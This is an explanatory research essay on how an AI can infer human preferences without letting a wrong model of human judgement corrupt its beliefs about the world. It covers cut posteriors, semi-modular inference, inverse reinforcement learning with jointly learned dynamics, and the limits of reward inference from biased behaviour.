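In general, the two methods break even when the bias b equals √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of trustworthy and doubtful observations. This is also the typical gap that chance alone would produce between the averages of the two groups. So when the choice between the methods is close, one cannot reliably tell from the data whether there is any bias.

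Frazier and Nott proved a much more general version of this trade-off. They considered misspecification so mild that standard tests cannot consistently detect it, even as the sample grows. In that setting the joint posterior has an unknown bias, while the cut posterior has more random error but, in large samples, no bias in the shared parameter.

They then proved that a suitable blend of the two has a lower expected error than the cut posterior. Point estimates from the cut are therefore "inadmissible", meaning that another method is never worse and sometimes better. The result depends on technical conditions and on a measure of accuracy that counts both bias and random error, so someone who cares only about avoiding bias could still prefer the cut.

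Their blend gives the joint posterior less weight the more it disagrees with the cut. In one version, the weight is the reduction in variance from using the joint posterior, divided by the squared distance between the cut and joint estimates, and capped at 1. In the biased-data example, where the estimates are about 0.06 and 0.52, this rule would give the joint posterior a weight of only about 2%.

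Frazier and Nott tested the blend on simulated data with 100 trustworthy observations and 1,000 doubtful ones, varying the share of the doubtful data that was contaminated. The joint posterior had a lower squared error than the cut posterior when contamination was low, but a higher error when contamination was high. The blend beat the cut posterior throughout, though the two were almost the same with a single unknown quantity and 90% contamination.

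### Letting some of the evidence through

Semi-modular inference is a family of compromises between the cut and the joint posterior. Carmona and Nicholls (2020) introduced it in *Semi-Modular Inference*. Their version weakens the human data by raising their probabilities to a power, γ, between 0 and 1:

P_γ(w | S, H) ∝ P(w | S) × the sum over v of P(H | w, v)^γ P(v)

If γ is 1, the sum is the ordinary feedback term and the result is the joint posterior. If γ is 0, every P(H | w, v)^γ equals 1, so the human data don't affect the estimate of the world and the result is the cut posterior. After estimating the state of the world, the AI infers preferences using the full likelihood of the human data, as it would under a cut.

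With γ = 0.5, each probability becomes its square root. For one detour, the sum for an unsafe bridge is √0.95, or about 0.975. For a safe bridge it is 0.9 × √0.05 + 0.1 × √0.90, or about 0.296. Each detour now multiplies the odds on "unsafe" by about 3.3 instead of 7. Three detours take the odds from 1:9 to about 4:1, a probability of 80%. (The order of the steps matters. Averaging over tastes first and then taking the square root would give 67%.)

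| Influence (γ) | Unsafe, after 3 detours | Each driver likes scenery, after 3 detours | Unsafe, after 10 detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cut) | 10% | 61% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 43% | 42% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 21% | over 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 1 (joint) | 97% | 11% | over 99.9% |

The last column shows a weakness of this method when people share an error. A lower influence makes each detour count for less, but with any influence above zero, enough detours can still outweigh the sensors. An influence of 0.4 gives 68% after three detours and more than 99.9% after ten. The human model that allowed for one rumour reaching every driver also gave 68% after three detours, but it could never go above 69%.

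Frazier and Nott's blend behaves differently because it averages the two posteriors directly. If each has a weight of one half, three detours give a probability of 54%, and no number of detours can raise it above 55%. A blend with a fixed weight therefore limits the total influence of the human data, while a fixed power limits only the influence of each observation. A limit on total influence looks more useful for errors that many people share.

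A full or partial cut can move the centre of the posterior because it weakens one source of data relative to the other. Weakening every source equally can make an AI less certain, but Pompe and Jacob note that in large samples it leaves the centre where it was.

### Choosing how much to let through

Jacob and colleagues propose choosing between a cut and a joint posterior by how well each one predicts data. A method scores higher the more probability it gives to each observation, based on the earlier ones. If the goal is to estimate parameters, they recommend first choosing the beliefs about the shared parameter that best predict the trusted data. Then, among the methods that keep those beliefs, they recommend choosing the one that best predicts the doubtful data.

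The biased-data example shows why the order matters. The joint posterior predicted the trusted data badly, but it beat the cut posterior on the doubtful data, scoring −1,423 against −1,443. The doubtful module alone scored best on the doubtful data, with −1,403. A method can predict biased data well by absorbing the bias.

This is a practical danger for AI developers, who may have far more ratings and choices than independent checks on the world. If they set the influence by testing how well the system predicts new human judgements, they could favour the setting that lets human errors into the world model. In the bridge example, a better test would use cases where drivers took detours and engineers then inspected the bridge.

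Carmona and Nicholls choose the influence γ by estimating how well each value would predict new data from both modules. In *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) point out that an analyst cannot just give the influence a prior and learn it from the same data as everything else, so they learn a probability distribution over possible influences from data they set aside. They also distinguish between predicting individual new observations and finding the parameter value that fits best overall, since these goals can require different influences. An AI that needs to know whether a bridge is safe has the second goal, at least if its trusted module is sound.

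Kock, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals*, allow several suspect modules, each with its own degree of influence. Their models describe each variable separately, then how the variables depend on one another. Ten variables could be cut or left uncut in 1,024 combinations, so they search efficiently over partial cuts instead of trying them all. In a simulation with two variables, one of them misspecified, a partial cut did better than a full cut or none. It improved the estimates of the dependence and of the misspecified variable but made those for the other variable slightly worse.

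The same approach could suit an AI that learns from several kinds of human judgement. The AI might give a lot of influence to an engineer's correction and much less to a click on the first item in a list. Setting each influence would still require trustworthy data, and *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) describes partial cuts as optimal only when the misspecification is mild.

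### Is it irrational to ignore evidence?

A cut deliberately leaves out some of the available data, all of which Bayes' rule would use. Plummer calls the result a valid probability distribution but "not a true posterior". Ignoring three detours looks irrational, because under the AI's own model they are about 350 times as probable if the bridge is unsafe as if it is safe.

But the figure of 350 comes from the human model, which may be wrong. If drivers often act on shared rumours, the detours are much weaker evidence than the AI calculates. The objection is strong when the human model is nearly right, but much weaker when the model is badly wrong.

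Cutting also has a more formal defence. Carmona and Nicholls proved that cut and semi-modular inference satisfy a set of rules for updating beliefs that is broader than Bayes' rule. One rule requires the final beliefs to be the same whether the data arrive all at once or in batches. Frazier and Nott likewise treat cutting as a method with its own justification rather than as an approximation to ordinary Bayesian inference. This defence answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that a cut is accurate, because an AI that ignored all data would also satisfy the rule about batches.

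Where possible, it is better to put the doubt into the human model itself, as the model with a shared rumour does. That model uses the detours as evidence but limits how far they can shift the AI's belief, and it follows Bayes' rule throughout. It gives a probability of 68%, compared with 97% from the joint posterior and 10% from the cut. Judged by that figure, the cut is further off than the joint posterior, so a cut can be the worse choice even when the human model is wrong in an important way.

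However, developers have to anticipate the error and, as the biased-data example showed, avoid badly underestimating its size. People also make many kinds of mistakes that nobody has yet described well enough to model. A cut only requires developers to decide which data to trust, not to describe the mistake. It is therefore most attractive when direct evidence about the world is plentiful and human errors are likely to be large, shared and hard to specify. If people know important things that the sensors cannot detect, a partial cut or a more accurate model of human judgement will probably work better.

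An AI could also compute both posteriors and compare them. Frazier and Nott developed diagnostics that show how sensitive the conclusions are to the link between modules. In the bridge example, the gap between 10% and 97% would be a good reason to send someone to inspect the bridge, though it would not show whether the drivers knew something or had heard a rumour.

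## What happens when algorithms learn dynamics and preferences together instead of in two stages?

Inverse reinforcement learning already has a method similar to the cut. An algorithm that infers a reward from a person's actions often isn't given the dynamics, so it must estimate both. It can first fit the dynamics to recorded transitions (which state followed which action), then hold them fixed while fitting a reward that explains the person's choices. As with a cut, the choices never alter the world model, but this two-stage estimation carries forward only a single best guess about the dynamics, whereas a cut also carries forward the uncertainty. The alternative is to fit dynamics and reward together, so that every choice can change both.

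### Optimism about luck

Joint fitting can make the world look kinder to a person's choices than it really is. The effect appears in its simplest form in control as inference, which turns planning into a question about probability: if an agent acted optimally, what probably happened? Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, weights every possible course of events by the exponential of its total reward. Suppose an action pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing:

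success: 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.8

failure: 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9

P(success | the agent acted optimally) ≈ 14.8 / 15.7 ≈ 94%

The probability of success has jumped from 10% to 94%, although nobody has seen the result. If somebody had heard the agent celebrating, a jump like this could be reasonable. But the intended assumption is only that the agent chose well, and choosing well does not make a lucky outcome more likely. (A weight above 1 is not a probability, but Levine points out that one can first subtract the largest reward from all the others. The answer stays the same.)

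The error affects both plans and inferred preferences. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, but this calculation gives it a value of log 15.7, or about 2.8, so an agent that planned this way would usually choose it over a guaranteed 2. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 understands the odds and chooses between the gamble and a guaranteed 1. They pick the gamble about 38% of the time. An AI that used the optimistic formula to interpret these choices would infer that the prize is worth about 2 to them, when it is actually worth 5.

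According to Levine, exact inference treats the agent as if it could control the dynamics as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the resulting optimism as an artifact. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) notes that the equations are similar but not identical to those for risk-seeking control.

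To fix this, Levine keeps every transition in the dynamics at its true probability and adjusts only the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. The gamble then goes back to a 10% chance of success and a value of 0.5.

This is quite similar to a cut. Among all distributions that leave the dynamics unchanged, the solution is the closest to the unrestricted answer in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and Liu and Goudie proved a similar result for the cut distribution. In the gamble, holding the dynamics fixed loses no information, because the AI already knows them and has observed nothing that bears on them. A cut, however, may lose information because it discards real observations, such as a driver's braking.

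Brian Ziebart's method of maximum causal entropy makes the same correction by a different route, and most current work on inverse reinforcement learning builds on it. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the principle of maximum entropy: among all the policies that match the average features of the observed behaviour, choose the least predictable one, because it assumes the least. The ordinary measure of unpredictability covers whole trajectories, meaning actions and outcomes together:

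entropy of the trajectory = entropy of the actions + entropy of the transitions

The last term rewards a policy for going wherever the environment is most random. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls it a "bonus entropy" and explains that Ziebart's method removes it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), a recent application of the method, explains that "causal" means each action may depend on the past but not on the future.

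Gleave and Toyer illustrate what goes wrong without the correction. A long route leads safely to a goal with a reward of 1. A shortcut leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state with a reward of −100, so its expected reward is −49.5. The uncorrected method treats reaching the goal by the shortcut as something the agent can choose, with a penalty of log 2, or about 0.7. If the agent discounts delayed rewards heavily enough, the method predicts that the agent will take the shortcut.

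Both corrections assume that the algorithm already knows the dynamics. If it has to learn them partly from choices, its estimates of the dynamics can reintroduce optimism.

### A case where joint learning wins

Experts mostly visit good states and take good actions, so recordings of their behaviour contain few transitions for anything else. But their choices also give evidence about the states and actions they avoid. If an expert always walks around a forest, walking through it is probably slow or risky.

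Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, built an algorithm on this idea. They distinguish the real dynamics from the expert's subjective dynamics, which are what the expert believes the dynamics to be. They then fit both, along with the reward, by maximizing

Σ log P(action | state, reward, subjective dynamics) + Σ log P(next state | state, action, real dynamics)

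In this general form, the real dynamics appear only in the sum over transitions, so the expert's choices do not affect the estimate of those dynamics and there is no feedback to cut.

In their experiment, however, Herman and colleagues assumed that the expert knew the real dynamics. The dynamics the expert believed in were therefore the real ones, so the expert's choices were evidence about the world. A simulated expert crossed a grid laid over a satellite image. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8. In forest it succeeded with probability 0.3, and otherwise the expert landed in a random other square within reach. The algorithm had to learn two reward weights and 45 parameters of the dynamics.

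They compared the joint method with a maximum causal entropy method that estimated the dynamics first and then kept them fixed. The joint method estimated both the dynamics and the expert's policy more accurately, and it needed far fewer demonstrations to predict the expert's behaviour well. It kept its advantage when they transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second satellite image.

This is good evidence for joint learning, but under the conditions that suit it best. The human model was correct, because the simulated expert knew the true dynamics and chose by exactly the rule that the algorithm assumed.

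*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023) goes further in the opposite direction from a cut. It takes the reward and the expert's policy as given and uses the expert's competence to learn the dynamics. The algorithm draws possible dynamics from a posterior based on recorded transitions, and rejects any draw in which an action the expert never takes would come within a set margin of the best one.

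One intended setting is healthcare, where clinicians leave many treatments untried in many situations. If the clinicians are competent, their choices are a sensible guide to how the untried treatments would perform. But if a hospital avoids a treatment only out of habit, the algorithm would accept only dynamics in which that treatment does worse than the ones the hospital uses, even if no patient had ever received it.

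A third option is not to estimate the dynamics at all. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, infer preferences directly from demonstrations. In their tests, which included blackjack, the results rivalled those of methods that were given the dynamics. An algorithm like this has no world model that a wrong model of human judgement could corrupt, but an AI needs a world model if it must predict the effects of new actions.

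### Weighing choices against transitions

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied joint learning with an adjustable weight, λ. For each recorded step, their objective combines two log probabilities:

log P(action | state, reward, dynamics) + λ × log P(next state | state, action, dynamics)

The dynamics here are the expert's subjective dynamics, and λ represents how accurate the researchers think they are. A high λ keeps them close to the recorded transitions.

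Dividing the objective by λ does not change which reward and dynamics fit best, but it makes λ easier to interpret because choices then have a weight of 1/λ. With λ = 1, the method fits all the data in the ordinary way. With λ = 10, choices have a tenth of their normal influence on the dynamics, much as they would with an influence of 0.1 in semi-modular inference. With λ = 0.001, they have a thousand times their normal influence. The reward appears only in the term for choices, so for any given dynamics the method picks the reward that best fits the choices.

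Wei and colleagues tried λ = 0.001, 0.5 and 10 on a 5×5 grid. The expert walked from the lower left corner to the upper right and could not move diagonally. Each learner was given 100 trajectories of 50 steps and had to infer how moves behave and the probability that each square was the expert's goal. For comparison, a two-stage learner fitted its dynamics first, froze them, and then learned the reward by the same rule as the others.

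| Learner | Probability on the true goal | Probability on the goal and the two squares beside it | Illegal moves in the learned dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.36 | 0.39 | Many, in random directions |
| Joint, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 | Many, mostly towards the goal |
| Joint, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 | Fewer |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 | Fewest |

With λ at 0.001, the learned dynamics included diagonal moves, which tended to point towards the goal. The model fits the expert's actions better when they seem to lead to more valuable squares, because the actions then look more sensible. The algorithm can achieve this by raising the reward of those squares or by distorting the dynamics, and at this setting the recorded transitions barely constrain the dynamics. The result is optimism like that in the gamble, but here it takes the form of a false belief about how the world works.

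This setting is far more extreme than ordinary joint inference. Wei and colleagues compare it to the algorithm of Herman and colleagues, which fits the general version of that algorithm, where the recorded transitions don't constrain the subjective dynamics. But the satellite-image experiment gave choices and transitions equal weight, as λ = 1 would.

The table also casts doubt on the idea that two-stage estimation will keep beliefs about the world sound. The two-stage learner made many illegal moves too, and it located the goal less well than the joint learners with λ at 0.5 and 10. Its illegal moves pointed in no particular direction, probably because it had few or no transitions for actions that the expert rarely took, and so had to guess. Since the world model is fixed before the reward is learned, a wrong guess can distort the reward. If the model contains a diagonal shortcut that does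 not exist, the algorithm can only explain why the expert never used it by adjusting the reward.

Reward and dynamics can compensate for each other much more generally. Suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 and otherwise to a state worth 0, and the expert discounts the next step by 10%. The next state then has a discounted expected value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. In a false model where the action leads to the better state 90% of the time, that value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the algorithm also lowers the action's immediate reward by 3.6, the action's total value and the expert's predicted behaviour stay the same. Wei and colleagues proved that a compensating reward exists for any false dynamics.

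So if an algorithm may give any reward to any action in any state, choices alone can never make one set of dynamics fit better than another. Choices affect the best-fitting world model only because the algorithm restricts the reward. In the five-by-five grid, the reward depended only on the square, so changing the dynamics could improve the fit. Such restrictions are part of the human model, and if they are wrong, the algorithm will draw wrong conclusions about the world.

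### Why a pessimistic model performed well

Joint learning also did well on harder problems. Wei and colleagues used the physics simulator MuJoCo to train three simulated robots to move: a running "half-cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Each robot had three alternative sets of recorded transitions, for a total of nine settings. Each learner also received ten expert trajectories. The weights corresponded to λ = 100, so choices had a hundredth of their normal influence on the dynamics.

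The strongest competitor to the joint methods was the two-stage method from *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024). The joint methods scored highest in six of the nine settings and very close to the best in two more. The two-stage method scored clearly higher in the remaining setting, where the recorded transitions covered little of what the expert did. Wei and colleagues took the competitors' scores from the 2024 paper instead of rerunning those methods.

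Their explanation for the success turns on what happens where data are missing. When λ is high, their objective comes close to

reward of the expert's behaviour in the real environment − value the learner could obtain in its learned model

The algorithm adjusts both the reward and the dynamics to make this difference large. The λ term constrains the dynamics where there are recorded transitions. Elsewhere the algorithm can change them freely, and it does so to make the learner's alternatives turn out badly. In effect, the learner plans against the worst dynamics compatible with the data.

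This guards against a common failure, in which a learner bases its whole plan on an action that looks better than it is because of an error in the learner's model. Wei and colleagues also proved a limit on the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's. The limit multiplies errors in imitating the expert by 1/(1 − discount factor), and includes a term for errors in the dynamics that grows with the square of that number. With a discount factor of 0.99, these multipliers are 100 and about 10,000, so even small errors in the dynamics can matter a lot.

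But an algorithm can perform well with false beliefs about the world. A model in which every untried action ends badly is useful for imitating a competent expert, even though it may be wrong about most of those actions. The MuJoCo results measure how well the robots moved, not how accurate the learned dynamics were, so they do not show that the algorithms learned anything true about physics from the expert's choices.

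### Caution without feedback

A two-stage learner can be cautious too. Zeng and colleagues first train several neural networks to predict what will happen next, using only recorded transitions. In the second stage, the learner loses reward for going where the networks are uncertain. This penalty encourages caution without letting the expert's choices change the world model.

Zeng and colleagues proved that, with enough transitions, the inferred reward explains the expert's behaviour nearly as well as the best possible reward. The transitions need to cover only the states and actions that the expert visits. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as much data.

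Their own MuJoCo tests fit this result. With the set of transitions that best covered the expert's behaviour, the half-cheetah reached 92% of the expert's score, the hopper 95% and the walker 78%. With a medium-quality set, they reached 63%, 70% and 74%.

The methods differ mainly in what they do about actions with no recorded transitions:

| Method | Dynamics where data are plentiful | Dynamics where data are missing |
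|---|---|---|
| Plain two-stage | Close to the recorded transitions | An arbitrary guess |
| Two-stage with a penalty | Close to the recorded transitions | A guess, which the learner has a reason not to rely on |
| Joint, low λ | Bent to make the expert's actions look good | Bent to fit the expert's choices |
| Joint, high λ | Close to the recorded transitions | Bent to make untried actions look bad |

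The plain two-stage learner is a poor approximation of a cut posterior. A cut posterior would keep the whole range of dynamics consistent with the observed transitions, so it would be very uncertain about the effects of an untried action instead of assigning it one arbitrary effect. The penalty method is closer to a cut because it keeps some measure of uncertainty about the dynamics. The grid experiment is therefore strong evidence against fixing a bad estimate of the dynamics, but much weaker evidence against cutting.

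The penalty has a drawback because Zeng and colleagues include it in their model of the expert as well as in the learner's plans. The algorithm therefore assumes that the expert avoids whatever the *learner* is unsure about. If the expert confidently enters a situation that the learner knows little about, the algorithm tends to infer that something there is especially valuable. This effect is small when the data cover the expert's behaviour well.

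### Experts who are wrong

In the experiments by Herman and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues, all the demonstrators were good at their tasks and none had been deliberately given a false belief. Demonstrators who believed a false rumour about a bridge would be a harder test for the algorithms.

Suppose an AI has thousands of records of cars crossing the bridge safely, but drivers now avoid it because of the rumour. With a high λ, the AI keeps accurate dynamics and attributes the detours to a taste for scenery, as it would with a cut. With a low λ, it can explain the detours by inferring that the bridge is dangerous. This may describe the drivers better, since they believe the bridge is dangerous. But the learner that Wei and colleagues describe uses the same dynamics to explain the drivers' behaviour and to plan its own, so it would start avoiding the bridge too.

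Now suppose the AI has no records of anyone crossing the bridge. The λ term then contains no data about crossing, so raising λ doesn't change what the AI concludes about it. The drivers' choices are the only evidence, and they all support the same conclusion. A high λ protects the world model only where the AI has direct data. Elsewhere, joint learning relies on the expert being right, but that is also where a competent expert can teach the AI the most.

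An AI could attribute a false belief to the drivers without adopting it if it modelled the real dynamics separately from the drivers' beliefs about them, as in the general formulation by Herman and colleagues. But this would add another set of unknowns, and reward and dynamics are already hard to tell apart. Wei and colleagues leave the search for suitable assumptions about biased demonstrators to future work.

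A direct test would give demonstrators a known false belief and then score the learned dynamics and reward separately. Task performance alone would not be enough, because a learner can perform well with inaccurate dynamics if the errors happen to help.

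## If beliefs about the world are protected, what happens to the inferred preferences?

A cut posterior leaves the human model as wrong as before. With a cut, the algorithm in the bridge example mistook the effect of a false rumour on the drivers for a taste for scenery. Several researchers have studied how wrong inferred preferences can get, mostly in settings where the algorithm already has correct beliefs about the world, which is the best a cut could achieve.

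### Nine days of procrastination

Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which the only unknowns concern the person. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. On any day she can do the work, with a penalty of 1, or wait, with no penalty. Finishing earns her a reward, R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. After the ninth day she can no longer earn it. The algorithm knows the deadline and the penalty for working, and has to infer R from what she does.

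A perfectly rational Alice would do the work on day 1 if R were large enough to justify the effort, and would never do it otherwise. The real Alice cares about the paper but waits until day 9.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. In a common version, an effort or reward that is d days away feels smaller by a factor of 1 + kd. With k = 1, working today takes an effort of 1, but working tomorrow feels like an effort of only 0.5, so on every day except the last Alice would rather put it off. Suppose the reward is 5 and always arrives on day 10. On day 9 it feels like 2.5, which is more than the effort of working, so she writes the paper.

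Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners. One assumed that Alice behaved optimally apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that R was less than 1, meaning that she did not care enough about the paper to write it. When she did the work on day 9, the learner could explain eight days of waiting followed by a day of work only by supposing that she acted largely at random, so its estimate of R went back to roughly where it had started.

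The other learner's model also included hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. Steinhardt and Evans add that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two learners.

A cut would not have helped the learner that assumed optimality, because it had no false beliefs about the world. An assistant that relied on that learner on day 6 might have taken the paper off Alice's to-do list.

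### When watching people is worse than not watching

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested a wider range of biases in simulated people. They started from the standard formula for the value of an action, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what is likely to follow, and changed one part at a time. For example, shortening the planning horizon made a person short-sighted, and raising the probability of good outcomes made them optimistic. Nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so with real people there is nothing to check the inferences against.

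In one experiment by Chan and colleagues, a learner tried to infer which of 64 possible reward functions a simulated person had. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one, so lower was better. A learner that ignored the person's behaviour and gave all 64 equal probability would score about 4.2. Learners that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational scored far worse than learners with the correct model, and sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour.

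This can happen because a learner with a wrong model can grow confident in the wrong answer. If it reduces the probability of the true reward function to one in a thousand, its score rises to 6.9. In one grid world, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. Under the Boltzmann model, this is evidence that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

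The model of the human did not have to be perfect. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was better than assuming none.

A bias can also make behaviour more informative if the learner models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, whatever their preferences. Their behaviour provided only 0.004 nats of information about the reward, out of a possible 1.39. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour provided 0.70 nats. There is therefore a lot to gain from a better human model, though most of these tests used small artificial environments.

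### Does a small mistake stay small?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a slightly wrong human model can, in the worst case, produce very wrong preferences. For some natural biases, though, the error in the preferences seems to stay small, in which case developers could keep improving their models and expect steady progress.

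Hong and colleagues' worst case involves a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. They proved that for any human model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. To construct such a person, they changed the model's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. This barely changes the person's overall behaviour, but the learner infers the reward from those actions alone.

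Real biases are unlikely to line up with the data so neatly. Hong and colleagues therefore added a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that an action's probability has a single peak as a reward parameter changes. If making chocolate more rewarding has already made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more rewarding still should not bring them back to vanilla. Under this condition,

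expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the human model and real behaviour

The number c measures how sharply the probability of an action falls away from its peak. The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the person visits. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves that limit. However, Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task where the condition fails.

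They also derived a limit on the divergence for people who have false beliefs about the dynamics, but it can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 80,000 times the error in the believed probabilities. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what happens in practice.

In three grid worlds, a simulated person could go to a distant goal or stop at a nearer place worth less. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The person either underestimated this risk or cared too little about the future, and the learner inferred their reward on the assumption that they did neither. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the person's behaviour moved further from the learner's model. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the learner had to infer where the player was trying to land.

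Hong and colleagues then collected Lunar Lander data from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. They trained a program to imitate these players and tested a series of human models, from a near-optimal player to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred landing site. This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer, and the researchers already had a good imitation of the players as a target.

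### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far human behaviour can depart from the three most common models of it before a learner with unlimited data draws wrong conclusions. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward to lead to the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

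| Human model | When the best policies are sure to be right | When the whole ranking is sure to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only if the person is exactly optimal and uses every best action | Never |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the person sometimes takes every action, but takes the best ones most often | If the person is Boltzmann-rational, whatever their β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | If the person maximizes causal entropy, whatever weight they give it |

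The Boltzmann model still identifies the best policies when people make many random mistakes, in almost any pattern, as long as the best action in each situation is the most common one. Alice's behaviour doesn't meet this condition, because the best action on day 1 is to write the paper and she reliably waits.

None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount rate or the dynamics. The 2023 analysis could not distinguish a small error in the reward from a large one, so Skalse and Abate's later study of sensitivity measured the distance between two reward functions, from 0 when they rank all policies the same way to 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. If the discount rate or the dynamics are even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

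A tiny mistake about how much someone values future rewards can greatly distort the preferences an AI infers. Suppose an option takes 950 units of reward from someone now and gives them 1,000 next year, and they value next year's rewards at 95% of this year's. The gain and the loss cancel, so they do not care whether they take it. An AI that puts the figure at 96% calculates that the option is worth 10. To explain their indifference, it has to infer a dislike of something about the option that is also worth 10. If the person's other preferences are worth about 1 each, this imaginary dislike is about ten times as strong as any of them.

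Errors in the dynamics work the same way. A bet that wins or loses 1,000 with equal probability is worth nothing on average, but an AI that puts the chance of winning at 51% values it at 20.

Cutting can therefore improve the inferred preferences indirectly, by stopping a wrong human model from distorting the AI's beliefs about the dynamics. This benefit depends on the person understanding the dynamics too. If they wrongly believe that the bet favours them, an AI that knows the true odds and assumes the person does too will still misread their choices.

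Skalse and Abate criticize several parts of the analysis by Hong and colleagues. The analysis assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and does not show when log-concavity holds. It also measures error by the ordinary distance between reward parameters, which can be tiny even when two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders.

The two sets of results are compatible, though. Skalse and Abate ask whether *any* possible reward function leads to a large error, including ones with huge gains and losses that nearly cancel. Hong and colleagues limit the average error under conditions that rule out many awkward cases. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing the range of possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward stays within the range. The experiments are reassuring for inferring a simple goal in a familiar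 task, but they are not a guarantee, and the lack of one matters more if the AI will optimize hard for whatever it has inferred.

### Could a capable learner work out the right human model?

A sufficiently capable AI might notice how people go wrong and correct its human model without help. The learner that considered hyperbolic discounting did something like this with Alice, but its designers had told it which biases to consider, and the hypotheses they gave it made different predictions about her behaviour.

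Bob, who smokes every day, is a harder case. One theory is that he values smoking, and another is that he doesn't but is addicted. Under either theory, he will buy cigarettes, smoke after dinner and walk to another shop if the nearest one is closed. If he says he wants to quit, that may be his real preference, or he may be saying what he thinks other people want to hear. People choose between these theories using their experience of addiction and their sense of what others value, and this reasoning is hard to write down as a formal rule.

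*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this problem is general. It divides a person into a reward function and a "planner", a rule for turning any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer perfect knowledge of the world's dynamics and of what the person would do in every state. Even then, every possible reward function fits the behaviour, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Protecting the observer's beliefs about the world could not solve this problem, because those beliefs are already perfect.

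Some of the explanations that fit Bob's behaviour are absurd. He might want nothing and smoke as a reflex. He might want exactly what he does at every moment and never make a mistake. Or he might hate everything he does and reliably choose whatever he hates most. If an AI cannot rule out any of the possible reward functions, then whatever it does, there is one under which its result falls short of the best by at least half the maximum possible amount.

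The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they argue that this does not help:

1. Any explanation that fits contains enough information to work out the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour.
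2. The absurd explanations consist of a description of the behaviour plus a few extra lines of code, so they are almost as short as possible.
3. A realistic explanation also has to settle which actions are mistakes. This takes extra information, so it will probably be longer.

An explanation can also be reversed with almost no added complexity. If Bob's actions fit with him being fairly good at getting what he wants, they fit equally well with him wanting the opposite and being fairly good at avoiding it.

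The argument is not conclusive, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann call their results semi-formal and apply them to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. Still, if an AI found the realistic explanation only because its designers had chosen a suitable language, its success would come from the designers' assumptions.

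More data would not help either. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem to choosing between two physical theories that make identical predictions. No experiment can change their relative probability, but this does not matter in physics because either theory can be used to make predictions. With Bob, the choice affects what an assistant does. If it thinks he values smoking, it might buy him cigarettes, but if it thinks he is addicted, it might help him quit.

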